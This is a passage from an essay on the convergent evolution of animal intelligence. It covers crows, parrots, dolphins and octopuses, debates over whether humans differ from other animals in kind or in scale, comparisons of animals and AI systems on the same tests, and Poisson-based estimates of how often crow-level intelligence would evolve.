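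The timing is also a problem for Manger's explanation. If Waugh and Thewissen are right, the first rise in relative brain size came several million years before the cooling. The later rise, in the lineage that led to dolphins, happened 15 to 20 million years ago, partly during a warm period. However, Manger and colleagues reported in 2021 finding a protein associated with heat production in over 90% of the cetacean cortical neurons they examined, compared with about a third in related hoofed mammals. Cetacean brains may well have adaptations for producing heat, but this doesn't explain why they became so large.

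Even if Manger were right, dolphins could still be intelligent, since an organ that evolved for one purpose can come to serve another. The larger consequence would be that we could learn very little from fossil skulls about when dolphins became intelligent, because we could no longer assume that larger brains meant greater intelligence.

### Whether dolphins need to be special

Onur Güntürkün argued in a 2014 article that other animals, some with much smaller brains, can do many of the same things as dolphins. Justin Gregg had made a similar case in his 2013 book *Are Dolphins Really Smart?* Both accepted that dolphins do well in many experiments, but disputed the belief that they are second only to humans in intelligence.

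For the argument from convergence, dolphins count as a separate origin of intelligence even if they are only about as clever as chimpanzees and crows. The case that dolphins have reached great-ape level is weaker when it rests on abilities that dogs, sea lions or marmosets share, because those abilities are too common to show it. Understanding word order and using name-like calls are both abilities of this kind.

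The evidence for dolphin intelligence is stronger when taken together. Dolphins have good memories, learn abstract rules, copy both sounds and movements, and manage complicated social relationships in the wild. No other non-primate mammal has shown such a wide range of abilities in experiments. But much of the laboratory evidence comes from one species, and some of it from a single dolphin. Bottlenose dolphins probably meet the definition of advanced animal cognition, though the evidence is better for learning and memory than for solving unfamiliar physical problems. The evidence for large whales comes almost entirely from field observations and brain anatomy, because animals as large as sperm whales can't be kept in a laboratory.

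### A body without hands

Part of the gap in physical problem solving may come from the dolphin's body. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, argue that an animal's body determines what it can do with the objects around it, and so affects how its thinking develops. A chimpanzee can crack nuts with a stone that a raven may be unable to lift. A dolphin can grip only with its mouth and cannot easily see what it is holding, so it may never get the experience with objects that a young ape or crow gets from play.

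Tests that require an animal to bend wire or join sticks are unfair to dolphins, so researchers have used gestures, sounds and paddles instead, which makes direct comparison with crows difficult. A dolphin that fails to make a tool may not have understood the problem, or may have understood it but been physically unable to act.

Cetaceans can make simple tools. In 2025 Michael Weiss and colleagues described orcas off Washington State that broke pieces off kelp stalks and rolled them between their bodies, apparently to groom each other. More advanced technology would be very hard for them to develop. Without hands, they cannot easily shape materials or fasten them together, and under water they cannot use fire to cook, harden clay or smelt metal. A tool left on the sea floor may drift away or disappear under sediment, so each generation would have trouble building on what the last had made.

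Dolphins could in principle be much cleverer than they are and still have no technology, so their lack of it is poor evidence about their minds. For the same reason, greater intelligence may have benefited them less than it benefited our ancestors, who could use a new idea to make a better spear or a warmer shelter. That may be why the average EQ of the dolphins' group levelled off so long ago, although the next improvement could also have been hard to evolve.

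## How far these animals are from human-level generality

Crows, cockatoos and dolphins can solve many kinds of problem, but none has learned algebra or improved a tool over hundreds of generations. These animals are evidence only about how easily intelligence evolves to their level, so the argument from convergence also requires a rough estimate of how far that level is from human intelligence.

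Researchers often judge how general an intelligence is by five capabilities:

- **Transfer:** using what was learned in one task to solve a different one.
- **Long-range planning:** working through several steps towards a distant goal.
- **Relational abstraction:** responding to how things are related, such as "same" or "inside", whatever the things look like.
- **Language:** combining signs by rules to express new meanings.
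- **Cumulative learning:** improving on what others have already learned, so that skills build up over generations.

The table shows where each group stands, with the quality of the evidence in brackets.

| Capability | Crows and ravens | Parrots | Octopuses and cuttlefish | Dolphins and whales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Substantial with food and objects (good) | Substantial in Goffin's cockatoos (good) | Some, between similar tasks (weak) | Rules applied to new sounds and commands (moderate, few animals) |
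| Long-range planning | Hours ahead, one or two steps (contested) | Carrying two tools for one job (weak) | Waiting about two minutes, carrying shelters (weak) | Hardly tested |
| Relational abstraction | Matching pairs by sameness (contested, two crows) | "Same" and "different" (mainly Alex) | Hardly tested | Rules based on word order (contested, two dolphins) |
| Language | None known; some control over calls (three birds) | Labels without grammar (few birds) | None known | Understanding of ordered commands (two dolphins); meaning of natural calls mostly unknown |
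| Cumulative learning | Possibly in leaf tools (weak) | New habits spread (good), with no clear sign that they build up | None known; even social learning is disputed | Traditions spread (good), with little sign that skills build up |

People are far ahead in every row, and furthest ahead in the last two. But simple forms of cumulative learning appear even in animals not usually compared with apes. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. The routes became more direct over successive replacements. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn from trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box that no bee had solved alone. The difference between people and crows is therefore probably more than the ability to build on another's knowledge. A pigeon's route stops improving once it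 is nearly straight, whereas a human invention often makes further inventions possible.

### One ability or a bundle of special ones

An animal could do well in several rows of the table because it has one general ability or a separate evolved mechanism for each kind of problem. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) explains why many biologists expect separate mechanisms. A specialised mechanism is quick and reliable, and natural selection can add one without disturbing the rest of the mind. An animal with a general ability has to work out which information matters and choose among a vast number of possible actions, often quickly, and it probably needs more brain tissue to do so. If this is right, general intelligence should be harder to evolve than clever behaviour.

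Psychologists look for a general ability by checking whether people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. They tend to, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, accounts for about 40% of the variation in their scores. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in animals, both by comparing species and by comparing individuals within a species.

In the best-known comparison between species, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland in 2011 collected published reports on 62 primate species and counted cases of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and feeding on hidden or protected foods. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor explained 65% of the variation between species. Species that scored high on this factor also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tasks. Robert Deaner and colleagues had earlier analysed laboratory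 tests and also found a consistent ranking of primates, with great apes at the top.

These counts depend heavily on a few animals. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds*, 96% of recorded tool use in non-human primates comes from three genera: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins. These genera still stand out after correction for how much researchers have studied them, so the pattern is real, but it may reflect what sets them apart more than primates in general.

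Rachael Shaw and colleagues gave 16 wild New Zealand robins six tasks in 2015, including colour discrimination, spatial memory and self-control. One factor explained 34% of the variation in the birds' performance. Studies of mice are larger and more numerous, and they usually find that one factor explains 30% to 40%. Mice that score high on this factor also do better on tests of reasoning, such as working out what an unfamiliar item means by ruling out the familiar ones.

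Those percentages look close to the human figure, but they can come from weak relationships. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of tasks and found an average of only 0.185. If *k* tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, the share of variation that the first factor explains is:

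share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

With six tasks and a correlation of 0.185, the share is 32%. Six unrelated tasks would give 17% in a very large sample, but chance would typically raise that to around 30% in a sample of 16 birds. The robins' 34% is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it is strengthened by the fact that all six tasks contributed to the factor in the same direction, which is less likely to happen by chance.

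Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks, and found no general factor in either. Four years later William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees most of the same tasks and found one that was about half heritable. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, found evidence against a single factor. Even self-control may not be one ability, since Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear pattern of correlation among several tests meant to measure it.

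*General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out that a general factor might also appear just because every task in the battery requires animals to associate a cue with food. Animals that are quicker at this would do better on every task, which would look like general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object more broadly that the factor is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait that could evolve.

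The most serious problem with using *g* here is that it describes differences among individuals in a population. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* distinguishes these differences from how general any one individual is. If every crow could solve every kind of problem equally well, their scores would not vary and no *g* factor would appear. A species of narrow specialists could show a strong *g* factor if healthier individuals scored higher across the tests.

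Few researchers have looked for the factor in the animals that matter most to the argument, such as crows and dolphins. The studies Burkart and colleagues list cover rodents, primates, dogs, robins and bowerbirds. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes similar results in most birds tested, though not in song sparrows. A convincing study of crows or dolphins would need many more animals than laboratories usually keep.

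Burkart and colleagues suggest treating variation in skills between individuals, and between genetically similar populations, as a different sign of general ability. A habit learned with effort can become so automatic that it looks like instinct, but other members of the species may never have learned it. New Caledonian crows' leaf tools, which occur in only some regions, and Sydney cockatoos' bin opening both vary in this way. Burkart and colleagues conclude that vertebrate minds, including ours, are mixtures of inherited and learned skills, in proportions that differ between species. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on crows and parrots. If it is right, the gap between these birds and people depends on what their general abilities allow them to do.

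### A difference of kind

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that the human mind works in a way no other animal's does. They accepted that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one thing being larger than another, but thought that only people reinterpret such relations as abstract structures in which different things can play the same role. For example, a person can see that a password is to an account as a key is to a lock, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

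In the usual test, relational matching, an animal sees two identical squares and has to choose between a pair of identical circles and a pair made up of a circle and a triangle. Neither option contains a square, so the animal has to choose the circles because they, like the squares, are identical to each other. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows did this spontaneously after training only on matching individual items by colour, shape or number.

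This is impressive, but Penn and colleagues had already proposed a simpler explanation for similar results in apes and monkeys. An animal could compare how varied each picture is and match low variety with low variety. A harder test would use relations in which the roles matter. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same amount of variety, so an animal would need a better grasp of the relation to match chases by who is chasing whom.

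A second proposal is that the difference lies in memory. In 2017 Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist published an analysis of 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell sequences apart. Animals often confused red followed by green with green followed by red, sometimes after thousands of trials, while people learned such tasks within tens of trials. The researchers proposed that each thing an animal perceives leaves a memory trace that fades, so the animal has a collection of stronger and weaker traces but no exact record of what came first. A mathematical model based on this idea predicted the animals' scores with an average error of about 6 percentage points. In 2023 Lind and colleagues reported that bonobos also had great difficulty with sequences of two colours.

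The dolphin Akeakamai distinguished "ball hoop fetch" from "hoop ball fetch", which seems to be a counterexample to the model. Some success of this kind is still consistent with the model, because the more recent gesture leaves the stronger trace. Success with long commands in which several positions matter would be harder to explain. Crows' success with nested brackets also seems to be a counterexample, but the brackets stayed on the screen, so the birds had less to remember.

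If the memory proposal is right, a limited change could have had enormous effects, because grammar, recipes and multi-step plans all depend on order. A difference of kind between humans and other animals may therefore not have been hard to evolve. The evidence for this proposal is more systematic than the evidence for relational reinterpretation, which consists mainly of simpler explanations for animals' successes, found case by case. But most of the 14 species tested were not especially clever, and the experiments include very little on parrots or dolphins.

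### A difference of scale

Alternatively, people may have more of what other animals already have. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that a general increase in the brain's capacity to process information can explain human abilities in language, mathematics and reasoning without a separate innovation for each. In *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* (2024), Nitrini suggests a version centered on one brain region, in which expansion of the prefrontal cortex supplied the working memory and self-control that language needed. Nitrini, a clinical neurologist, presents this as his opinion.

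Colombo and Scarf (2020) find no differences of kind in intelligence among non-human vertebrates in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* They argue that when a species fails at something others can do, experimenters have usually failed to adapt the test to that species. This makes it more plausible that human intelligence also differs only in degree, though humans could still be the one exception.

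Neuron counts are a rough test of the scale account. The table gives them for the whole brain and for the pallium, which in mammals is mostly cerebral cortex.

| Animal | Pallium or cortex | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Common octopus | No pallium | Under 0.2 billion, with about 0.3 billion more in the arms |
| Raven | 1.2 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 1.7 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 1.9 billion | 3.1 billion |
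| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 257 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 billion (estimate) | 28 billion (estimate) |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 13 billion | No reliable count |
| Human | 16 billion | 86 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion | No reliable count |
| Orca | 43 billion | No reliable count |

The bird figures come from Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that parrots and songbirds have much more densely packed neurons than mammals do. A macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams but has more neurons in its pallium than a macaque's has in its cortex. This removes the old objection that birds' brains are too small for intelligence. In 2022, Daniel Sol and colleagues found that among 111 bird species, those with more neurons in the pallium were more inventive in the wild.

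Other comparisons fit the scale account less well. Ravens have about a fifth as many of these neurons as chimpanzees, yet did about as well as great apes on much of the primate test battery. Macaws have more of them than ravens do, but scored at chance on a version of the same tests. If the macaws' upbringing explains their failure, the scores are too unreliable to support the scale account either. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement, so the location of neurons clearly matters as well as their number.

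Pilot whales and orcas are the hardest cases, because their published counts of cortical neurons exceed the human count. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) for pilot whales, and Sam Ridgway and colleagues (2019) for orcas, counted neurons in thin slices of cortex and scaled up. The human figure in the table comes from a different method, which breaks the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample. Counts from slices give people 19 to 23 billion neurons, so the whales' lead is about twofold rather than nearly threefold. Other researchers doubt that the lead exists. Rodrigo Kazu and colleagues predicted far lower numbers for whales from the way neuron counts increase with brain size in hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives.

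If the higher counts are correct, the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain the human lead. Defenders of the scale account could reply that a whale's neurons are further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them, or that whales use much of their cortex to process sound. They could add that an animal without hands has fewer opportunities to show what it can do. All of these replies are plausible, but they explain the human lead by scale combined with speed, wiring or a suitable body.

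Culture could also have turned a small initial difference into a large one. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes how animals that depend on learning from one another may come under selection for larger brains and longer childhoods, which would make them better at such learning. In support of this idea, Pika and colleagues cite Herrmann's finding that children aged two and a half were no better than chimpanzees at tasks about the physical world, but much better at social ones. A general increase in capacity should have improved both. However, the testers were human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

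The evidence doesn't settle whether these animals differ from people in kind or only in scale, but it counts against the simplest version of each view. Crows and parrots show at least some of the abstraction that Penn and colleagues attribute only to people, and whales may have more cortical neurons than people do without having comparable abilities.

### Whether a crow's way of thinking could be extended

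Shulman and Bostrom worry that a crow's kind of brain might be impossible to build up to human level. If people differ from other animals only in scale, a larger version of a crow's brain might think much as we do, but if they differ in kind, it might only do better at what crows already do.

Comparing related species is one way to test whether the method can be extended. If it can, larger brains should bring a wider range of abilities as well as better scores on familiar tasks. Sol's result gives some support to this, but it concerns new ways of feeding, and a bird could get better at finding those without getting any closer to language or abstract reasoning.

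Experimenters could also make one task progressively deeper, for example by testing crows that can nest two pairs of brackets on four or five. If their accuracy falls gradually as the sequence gets longer, they may have the right rule but not enough memory to apply it, and a larger brain might fix that. If they fail as soon as they cannot rely on familiar pairs of neighbouring symbols, they probably never had the rule.

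The most direct test would be to model a crow's pallium on a computer, enlarge the model and see what else it could learn. This would remove the limits that flight puts on a real bird's brain. But researchers would need to know much more about the wiring and learning rules than they do now.

It is unclear how far an octopus's nervous system works as a single system. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and adding more there might improve its grip without improving its reasoning. In 2020 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues found that octopuses could learn to steer a single arm through a simple maze using what the arm felt, which suggests that information from the arms reaches the central brain and can guide learning. General intelligence requires at least this, but the result is far from showing that a nervous system of this kind could be scaled up to achieve it.

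The evidence is currently stronger for crows. They use the same forebrain hub in many kinds of task, and birds with more neurons in the pallium tend to be more flexible. But even if crows' brains proved easy to extend, the reason might be the lucky shared inheritance that Shulman considers possible.

### Animals and AI systems on the same tests

Researchers can also use tests from animal research to compare animals with machines. Matthew Crosby and colleagues created the Animal-AI Testbed, a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and tunnels, and used it for a competition in 2019. As in laboratory experiments with animals, the programs had to do things like reach food behind a transparent barrier or remember where it went out of sight. Competitors knew what objects the arena could contain but did not see the tests in advance, so their programs had to apply what they had learned to new tasks.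 The best programs were good at finding visible food but poor at tracking hidden food or using objects as tools. In a later study by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, children aged 6 to 10 did about as well as the programs at simple navigation and much better at the harder tests.

In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues had large language models control the simulated animal. Leading models of the time could complete some of the tasks without special training, though children did better. AI has advanced so much since then that these scores don't show what current systems can do. Object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, has remained a focus of this research, and *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) draws on several of the Animal-AI studies.

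Few experiments give animals and machines the same experience. A 2023 study by Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood came close by simulating what newly hatched chicks had seen while growing up in a chamber with a single virtual object. They trained a standard type of image-recognition network on these simulated views, and it learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. The result suggests that, at least for this task, such networks do not need more visual experience than a chick does.

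*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) argues that researchers should test machines as carefully as they test animals, by ruling out other explanations for success and allowing for each system's limitations. For example, when a chatbot solves a classic puzzle, the answer may have been in its training data, much as Betty the crow may already have bent plant stems before she bent a wire.

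Language models provide some evidence on whether the gap is one of kind or of scale. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that one such model, GPT-3, matched or beat college students on many analogy problems. Holyoak was one of the three researchers who had argued in 2008 that such reasoning set people apart from animals. GPT-3 was mainly a larger version of earlier models, which favours a difference of scale. But it was trained on a huge amount of human writing, which is full of analogies, so its results do not show that a crow with a larger brain would discover them unaided. Other researchers found that its scores fell when they changed the problems in unfamiliar ways.

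The leading AI systems of late 2026 have almost the opposite strengths to a crow. They are best at language, mathematics and programming, where no animal does anything comparable, and they are trained on a vast written record of human knowledge. A crow learns from its own experience and a few relatives, while controlling a body that has to find food and avoid predators every day. We therefore can't infer from an AI system's success at mathematics that it first developed anything like a crow's intelligence, or tell much from a crow's skill with sticks about how close its brain is to one that could do mathematics.

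## From a count of origins to an estimate of how easily intelligence evolves

Even one clever lineage outside the human line is evidence against a hard step on the way to crow-level intelligence. If there are several, their number can give a rough estimate of how often such intelligence evolves. But the number depends on how clever an animal has to be to qualify, and on whether related animals count as one origin or two.

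### Low, middle and high counts

Mussini counts at least eight lineages in which social, tool-using intelligence evolved: corvids, parrots, cetaceans, elephants and their relatives, cephalopods, South American monkeys, Old World monkeys, and apes. Apes have to be excluded because they are on the human line. That leaves seven, or eight if octopuses are counted separately from squid and cuttlefish.

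Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times among primates, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. The great ape origin is again excluded because it is on the human line. Baboons and macaques are on a side branch, but they count only if the ancestor they share with apes was not yet clever, as fossil braincases suggest. Otherwise, they inherited their intelligence from an origin on the human line.

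It is less clear that monkeys reach the level of great apes. The count of four origins is based on a single statistical factor, and Burkart and colleagues warn that researchers still need to check whether such factors measure general intelligence in primates.

Elephants are a borderline case for a different reason. Few experiments have tested them on unfamiliar problems. Mussini notes that wild elephants break off branches to make fly swats, and that captive elephants can use a range of unfamiliar tools. Elephants also have exceptionally good memories and do well with numbers.

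These choices lead to three reasonable counts:

| Count | Origins outside the human line | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Crows and parrots, treated as one | 1 |
| Middle | Corvids, parrots, cetaceans, elephants | 4 |
| High | The middle four, South American monkeys, Old World monkeys, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 8 |

The low count suits someone who wants good experimental evidence of solving new physical problems and suspects that the common ancestor of crows and parrots was already clever. The middle count includes dolphins and elephants on broader evidence but leaves out cephalopods, whose problem solving looks less advanced. Counting baboons separately from macaques, and spider monkeys separately from capuchins, would raise the high count to ten. Someone who thinks that no bird has really matched the apes would count zero.

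### Rerunning one history

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if life evolved again from some point in the distant past. As Blount explains in *Replaying evolution* (2017), Gould thought the outcome was so sensitive to the details of history that chance would play a very large part. With a count of origins, we can roughly calculate how likely it is that no animal would become as clever as a crow if animals evolved again on the same planet for the same length of time.

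The usual model for counting rare events is the Poisson distribution. It applies when there are many opportunities, each with a small chance of success, and when one success doesn't affect the others. If λ is the expected number of origins in one history, the probability of exactly *k* origins is:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × *e*^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

The probability of no origins is therefore *e*^(−λ). We have to estimate λ from only one history. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns credence to the possible values of λ before we look at the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice when we know very little in advance. Here it is proportional to 1 ÷ √λ, and it gives the same answer whether we work with the number of origins per history or the average wait between them.

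Multiplying this prior by the probability of seeing *k* origins gives a credence in each value of λ proportional to λ^(*k* − ½) × *e*^(−λ). This is a gamma distribution, written Gamma(*k* + ½, 1), and its average is *k* + ½. Averaging *e*^(−λ) over that distribution then gives a simple result:

Chance of no origin in a rerun = 2^(−(*k* + ½))

| Count | *k* | Average estimate of λ | 95% interval for λ | Chance of none in a rerun |
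|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1–4.7 | 35% |
| Middle | 4 | 4.5 | 1.4–9.5 | 4% |
| High | 8 | 8.5 | 3.8–15.1 | 0.3% |

Even with four origins the estimate is imprecise, because four could easily have occurred if the expected number, λ, were two or eight. If we knew that λ was exactly 4, the chance of no origin would be 1.8%, but allowing for lower values raises it to 4.4%.

The prior matters most when the count is low. A prior that treats all values of λ as equally likely gives a 25% chance of failure for one origin and 3% for four. One that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, and so puts more weight on very small values, gives 50% and 6%. With eight origins, all three priors give less than half a percent. Including apes by mistake also matters most when the count is low. Raising the count from one to two would cut the chance of failure from 35% to 18%.

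A rerun has to start from an ancestor that all the counted lineages share. For the middle count, this is the early land vertebrate from which birds and mammals descend. The 4% therefore applies only once such an animal has evolved, and doesn't include the chance that one evolves.

### Origins that are not independent

The Poisson model treats each origin of intelligence as independent, but crows and parrots inherited the same kind of forebrain, and dolphins and elephants both inherited a neocortex. A feature that arose by chance in an early bird might have made both crows and parrots likely to evolve intelligence. Similarly, all mammals nurse their young, and if long parental care makes learning more useful, the evolution of nursing could have favoured intelligence in several mammal lineages.

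Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the luck was in the shared ancestors. The middle count would then contain two lucky events, one in birds and one in placental mammals, and the high count would contain three, with cephalopods as the third. A rerun would produce no clever animals only if none of these events happened, so the calculation should use the number of events instead of the number of lineages:

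| Count | Lineages | Chance of none if all are independent | Lucky events | Chance of none if relatives share their luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 4% | 2 | 18% |
| High | 8 | 0.3% | 3 | 9% |

The truth is probably in between, since most birds and placental mammals inherited these features without becoming especially clever. But early placental mammals were also our ancestors, so the selection effect could hide any luck in how their brains were built. In that case, only the birds would be evidence that a land vertebrate is likely to produce clever descendants, and the chance of failure would go back up to 35%. Dolphins, elephants and monkeys therefore add much less to the argument than you would expect from their number.

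Biologists have found other reasons to expect related species to evolve the same traits repeatedly. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes earlier research in which the longer ago species had split, the less likely they were to evolve the same adaptation through the same genes. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that distant relatives start from different places and that random mutations then make them diverge further. If so, a second intelligent monkey would be much less surprising than an intelligent octopus, and one secure case among cephalopods would be stronger evidence that intelligence evolves easily than several among primates.

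Early origins of a trait can also make later ones less likely. The ability to live on energy from light arose in only two fundamentally different ways, both early in the history of life. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* attributes this to the first two kinds of organism filling the available niches, so that any newcomer would have lost out to them even if it could evolve easily. *The Cosmic Zoo*, which judges how likely innovations are from how often they happened, calls this kind of model "Pulling Up the Ladder".

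A low count would then underestimate how easily a trait evolves. For example, crows may have kept other songbirds in their habitats from becoming clever, because crows already take the food that a clever songbird would live on. Crows can hardly have affected dolphins, however. Such competition is therefore more likely to prevent further origins within a group than to keep whole groups from becoming intelligent.

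### A high rate per planet and a tiny rate per species

Even with four origins of intelligence on Earth, most lineages never evolved it. If 10 million animal species are alive today and they make up 1% of all that have ever lived, there have been a billion in total, or 250 million for each origin.

Both descriptions are correct. A lottery in which each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance will still have plenty of winners if enough people buy tickets. The Poisson model uses only the expected number of origins, so it gives the same result for a hundred lineages that each have a 1 in 20 chance as for a hundred million that each have a 1 in 20 million chance, because the expected number is five in both cases.

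The right denominator depends on the question. We need the rate per planet to judge whether a planet with land vertebrates is likely to produce clever animals, and the rate per lineage, which is very low, to judge whether squirrels will become as clever as crows. A low rate per lineage doesn't show that intelligence is hard to evolve, because for most animals a larger brain may use more energy than it helps them obtain. Clams and beetles, for example, have done very well without much intelligence.

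The rate per planet also depends on how much life the planet has. If another planet has a tenth as many evolving lineages as Earth, each with the same small chance, the middle count (*k* = 4) gives an expected 0.45 origins there, compared with 4.5 on Earth. The chance of no origin is (1 + *s*)^(−(*k* + ½)), where *s* is the size of the planet's evolutionary history relative to Earth's. For this planet, it is 65%. Four origins on Earth are therefore good evidence that clever animals would evolve again here, but much weaker evidence that they would evolve on a planet with less life.

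### When the rate changes over time

The reasoning so far does not assume that origins are equally likely at all times. For a rerun of evolution that lasts as long as the original, only the expected total number of origins matters. How their likelihood changes over time matters for a planet with a shorter or longer history.

The four origins in the middle count all seem to fall within the last 40 million years, out of the 320 million since birds and mammals split. If the rate of origins had been constant, the chance of this would be (40 ÷ 320)⁴, or about 1 in 4,000. Treating the four as only two independent events raises it to 1 in 64, which is still low. Intelligent lineages that died out could change this result, but fossil skulls show little sign of them.

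Now suppose that the rate doubled every 50 million years. The chance that all four origins would fall in the last 40 million years rises to about 3%. This rate of growth is only an illustration, but it has a large effect on what to expect from histories of different lengths:

| Length of history compared with Earth's | Chance of none, constant rate | Chance of none, rate doubling every 50 million years |
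|---|---|---|
| 100 million years shorter | 9% | 38% |
| The same | 4% | 4% |
| 100 million years longer | 2% | 0.07% |

Mussini's explanation for a rising rate begins with a random walk. If the intelligence of each lineage drifts up or down by chance but cannot fall below zero, the lineages spread out over time and the cleverest ones get further from zero, even if natural selection doesn't favour intelligence overall. Bogonovich (2011), in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*, presented a quantitative method for testing this idea, which he called the diffusion hypothesis. According to Mussini, models of this kind suggest that drift alone may be too slow to explain how quickly maximum brain size rose.

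Mussini therefore adds a growing number of species. More species means more simultaneous random walks, and so more chances that one will go far. New species also create opportunities for others, as flowering plants did for birds and mammals that eat fruit, nectar and seeds.

The long-fuse model, which Mussini takes from Bogonovich, puts more weight on changes within a lineage. In this model, intelligence depends on many small improvements that build on one another, not on a few hard steps, so its probability rises gradually over a long period. This is compatible with the growing-supply idea, and Mussini uses both, but they lead to different predictions for a planet with few lineages. Clever animals should take much longer to appear there if the number of lineages matters most, whereas the delay should be closer to Earth's if each lineage mainly needs time to accumulate improvements.

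Under either explanation, a long wait doesn't have to mean that intelligence needed great luck. Mussini cites estimates that animal life on Earth could last about 1.8 billion years in all, of which roughly a third has passed. An outcome that takes 500 million years to become likely would still have most of that time left to occur.

The evidence that the rate really grew is mixed. Mussini reproduces a graph that Dale Russell published in 1983, in which the highest EQ of each period follows this line:

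ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − *t*) − 6.23

Here *t* is the age in millions of years. The highest EQ doubles about every 51 million years, passing 1 around the time most dinosaurs died out and reaching 2.6 today. But Russell had no early brains to measure, so he used living lancelets, lampreys and coelacanths as stand-ins for early animals. Three of his recent points are species of *Homo*, so part of the rise comes from the human line, where observers would find large brains in any case. Researchers also disagree about whether the number of species has grown exponentially. Some think that it levels off and that uneven sampling of fossils has exaggerated the increase.

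### Innovations that happened once

Biologists can count the origins of many innovations besides intelligence at the level of crows and apes. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The 23 include the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. Most of them are more than half a billion years old, while the repeated ones tend to be younger.

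Biologists usually infer that an innovation was unlikely if it evolved only once, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains. Vermeij thought that many ancient innovations only look unique because evidence of their other origins has disappeared. If an innovation evolved twice 600 million years ago, and one lineage died out without leaving recognisable fossils, biologists today would count only one origin. Vermeij concluded that most innovations would probably appear again if life started over, though at different times and in different forms.

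If Vermeij is right, recent innovations normally evolve more than once, and intelligence fits that pattern. But older innovations may look unique either because evidence of other origins was lost or because they were hard to evolve. Sex and the genetic code arose in the lineage leading to humans, where a truly hard step would also look like an old, unique innovation. Vermeij's comparison therefore can't show that the early steps were easy. The 78 innovations are also not a random sample, because biologists tend to notice the ones that became important.

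Vermeij and Tracy Thomson have since studied molluscs, which have a much better fossil record. They identified 96 traits, such as the spiral shell, that molluscs had evolved during their 540-million-year history (UC Davis, *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined*). Of these, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years, or about one every 2 million years. The other 50 appeared over the next 444 million years, or about one every 9 million, even though the number of mollusc species was increasing.

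This counts against the idea that more species bring more novelty, but it doesn't refute Mussini. Vermeij and Thomson were counting the first appearance of each trait, and they found that many traits later evolved repeatedly. Once the easiest designs have evolved, first appearances can become rarer even as repeats become more common. Mussini's argument is about how often lineages reach a high level of an ability that many animals have to some degree. More species could make that happen more often, even if new structures were becoming rare.

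### Which animals researchers choose to test

Researchers test ravens and dolphins because people already think these animals are clever, and each new success attracts more research. A species that scientists have watched for thousands of hours will also have more recorded cases of tool use than one they have hardly studied. Reader and colleagues estimated how much research each primate species had received and corrected their figures for it. The same correction is much harder across crows, dolphins and octopuses because researchers test them in such different ways.

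Uneven research can make the count too high or too low. Heavily studied animals have more chances to pass a test by luck or through a flaw in the method, so some of the accepted origins may not be real. Little-studied animals may be cleverer than anyone realises. Seed and colleagues included hyenas and the dog family among their likely cases of independent intelligence, but neither is in the counts above. If researchers had recognised only half of the clever lineages, a count of four would imply an average of nine origins per rerun, and the chance of a rerun producing none would fall from 4% to 0.7%.

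The threshold for counting a lineage as intelligent is a subtler problem. People often define advanced animal cognition as the level of great apes, crows, parrots and dolphins, so crows, parrots and dolphins meet it by definition. Because abilities vary more or less continuously across species, researchers can nearly always find a level that several lineages have reached. If they set the threshold after seeing the results, they can get almost any count between zero and ten.

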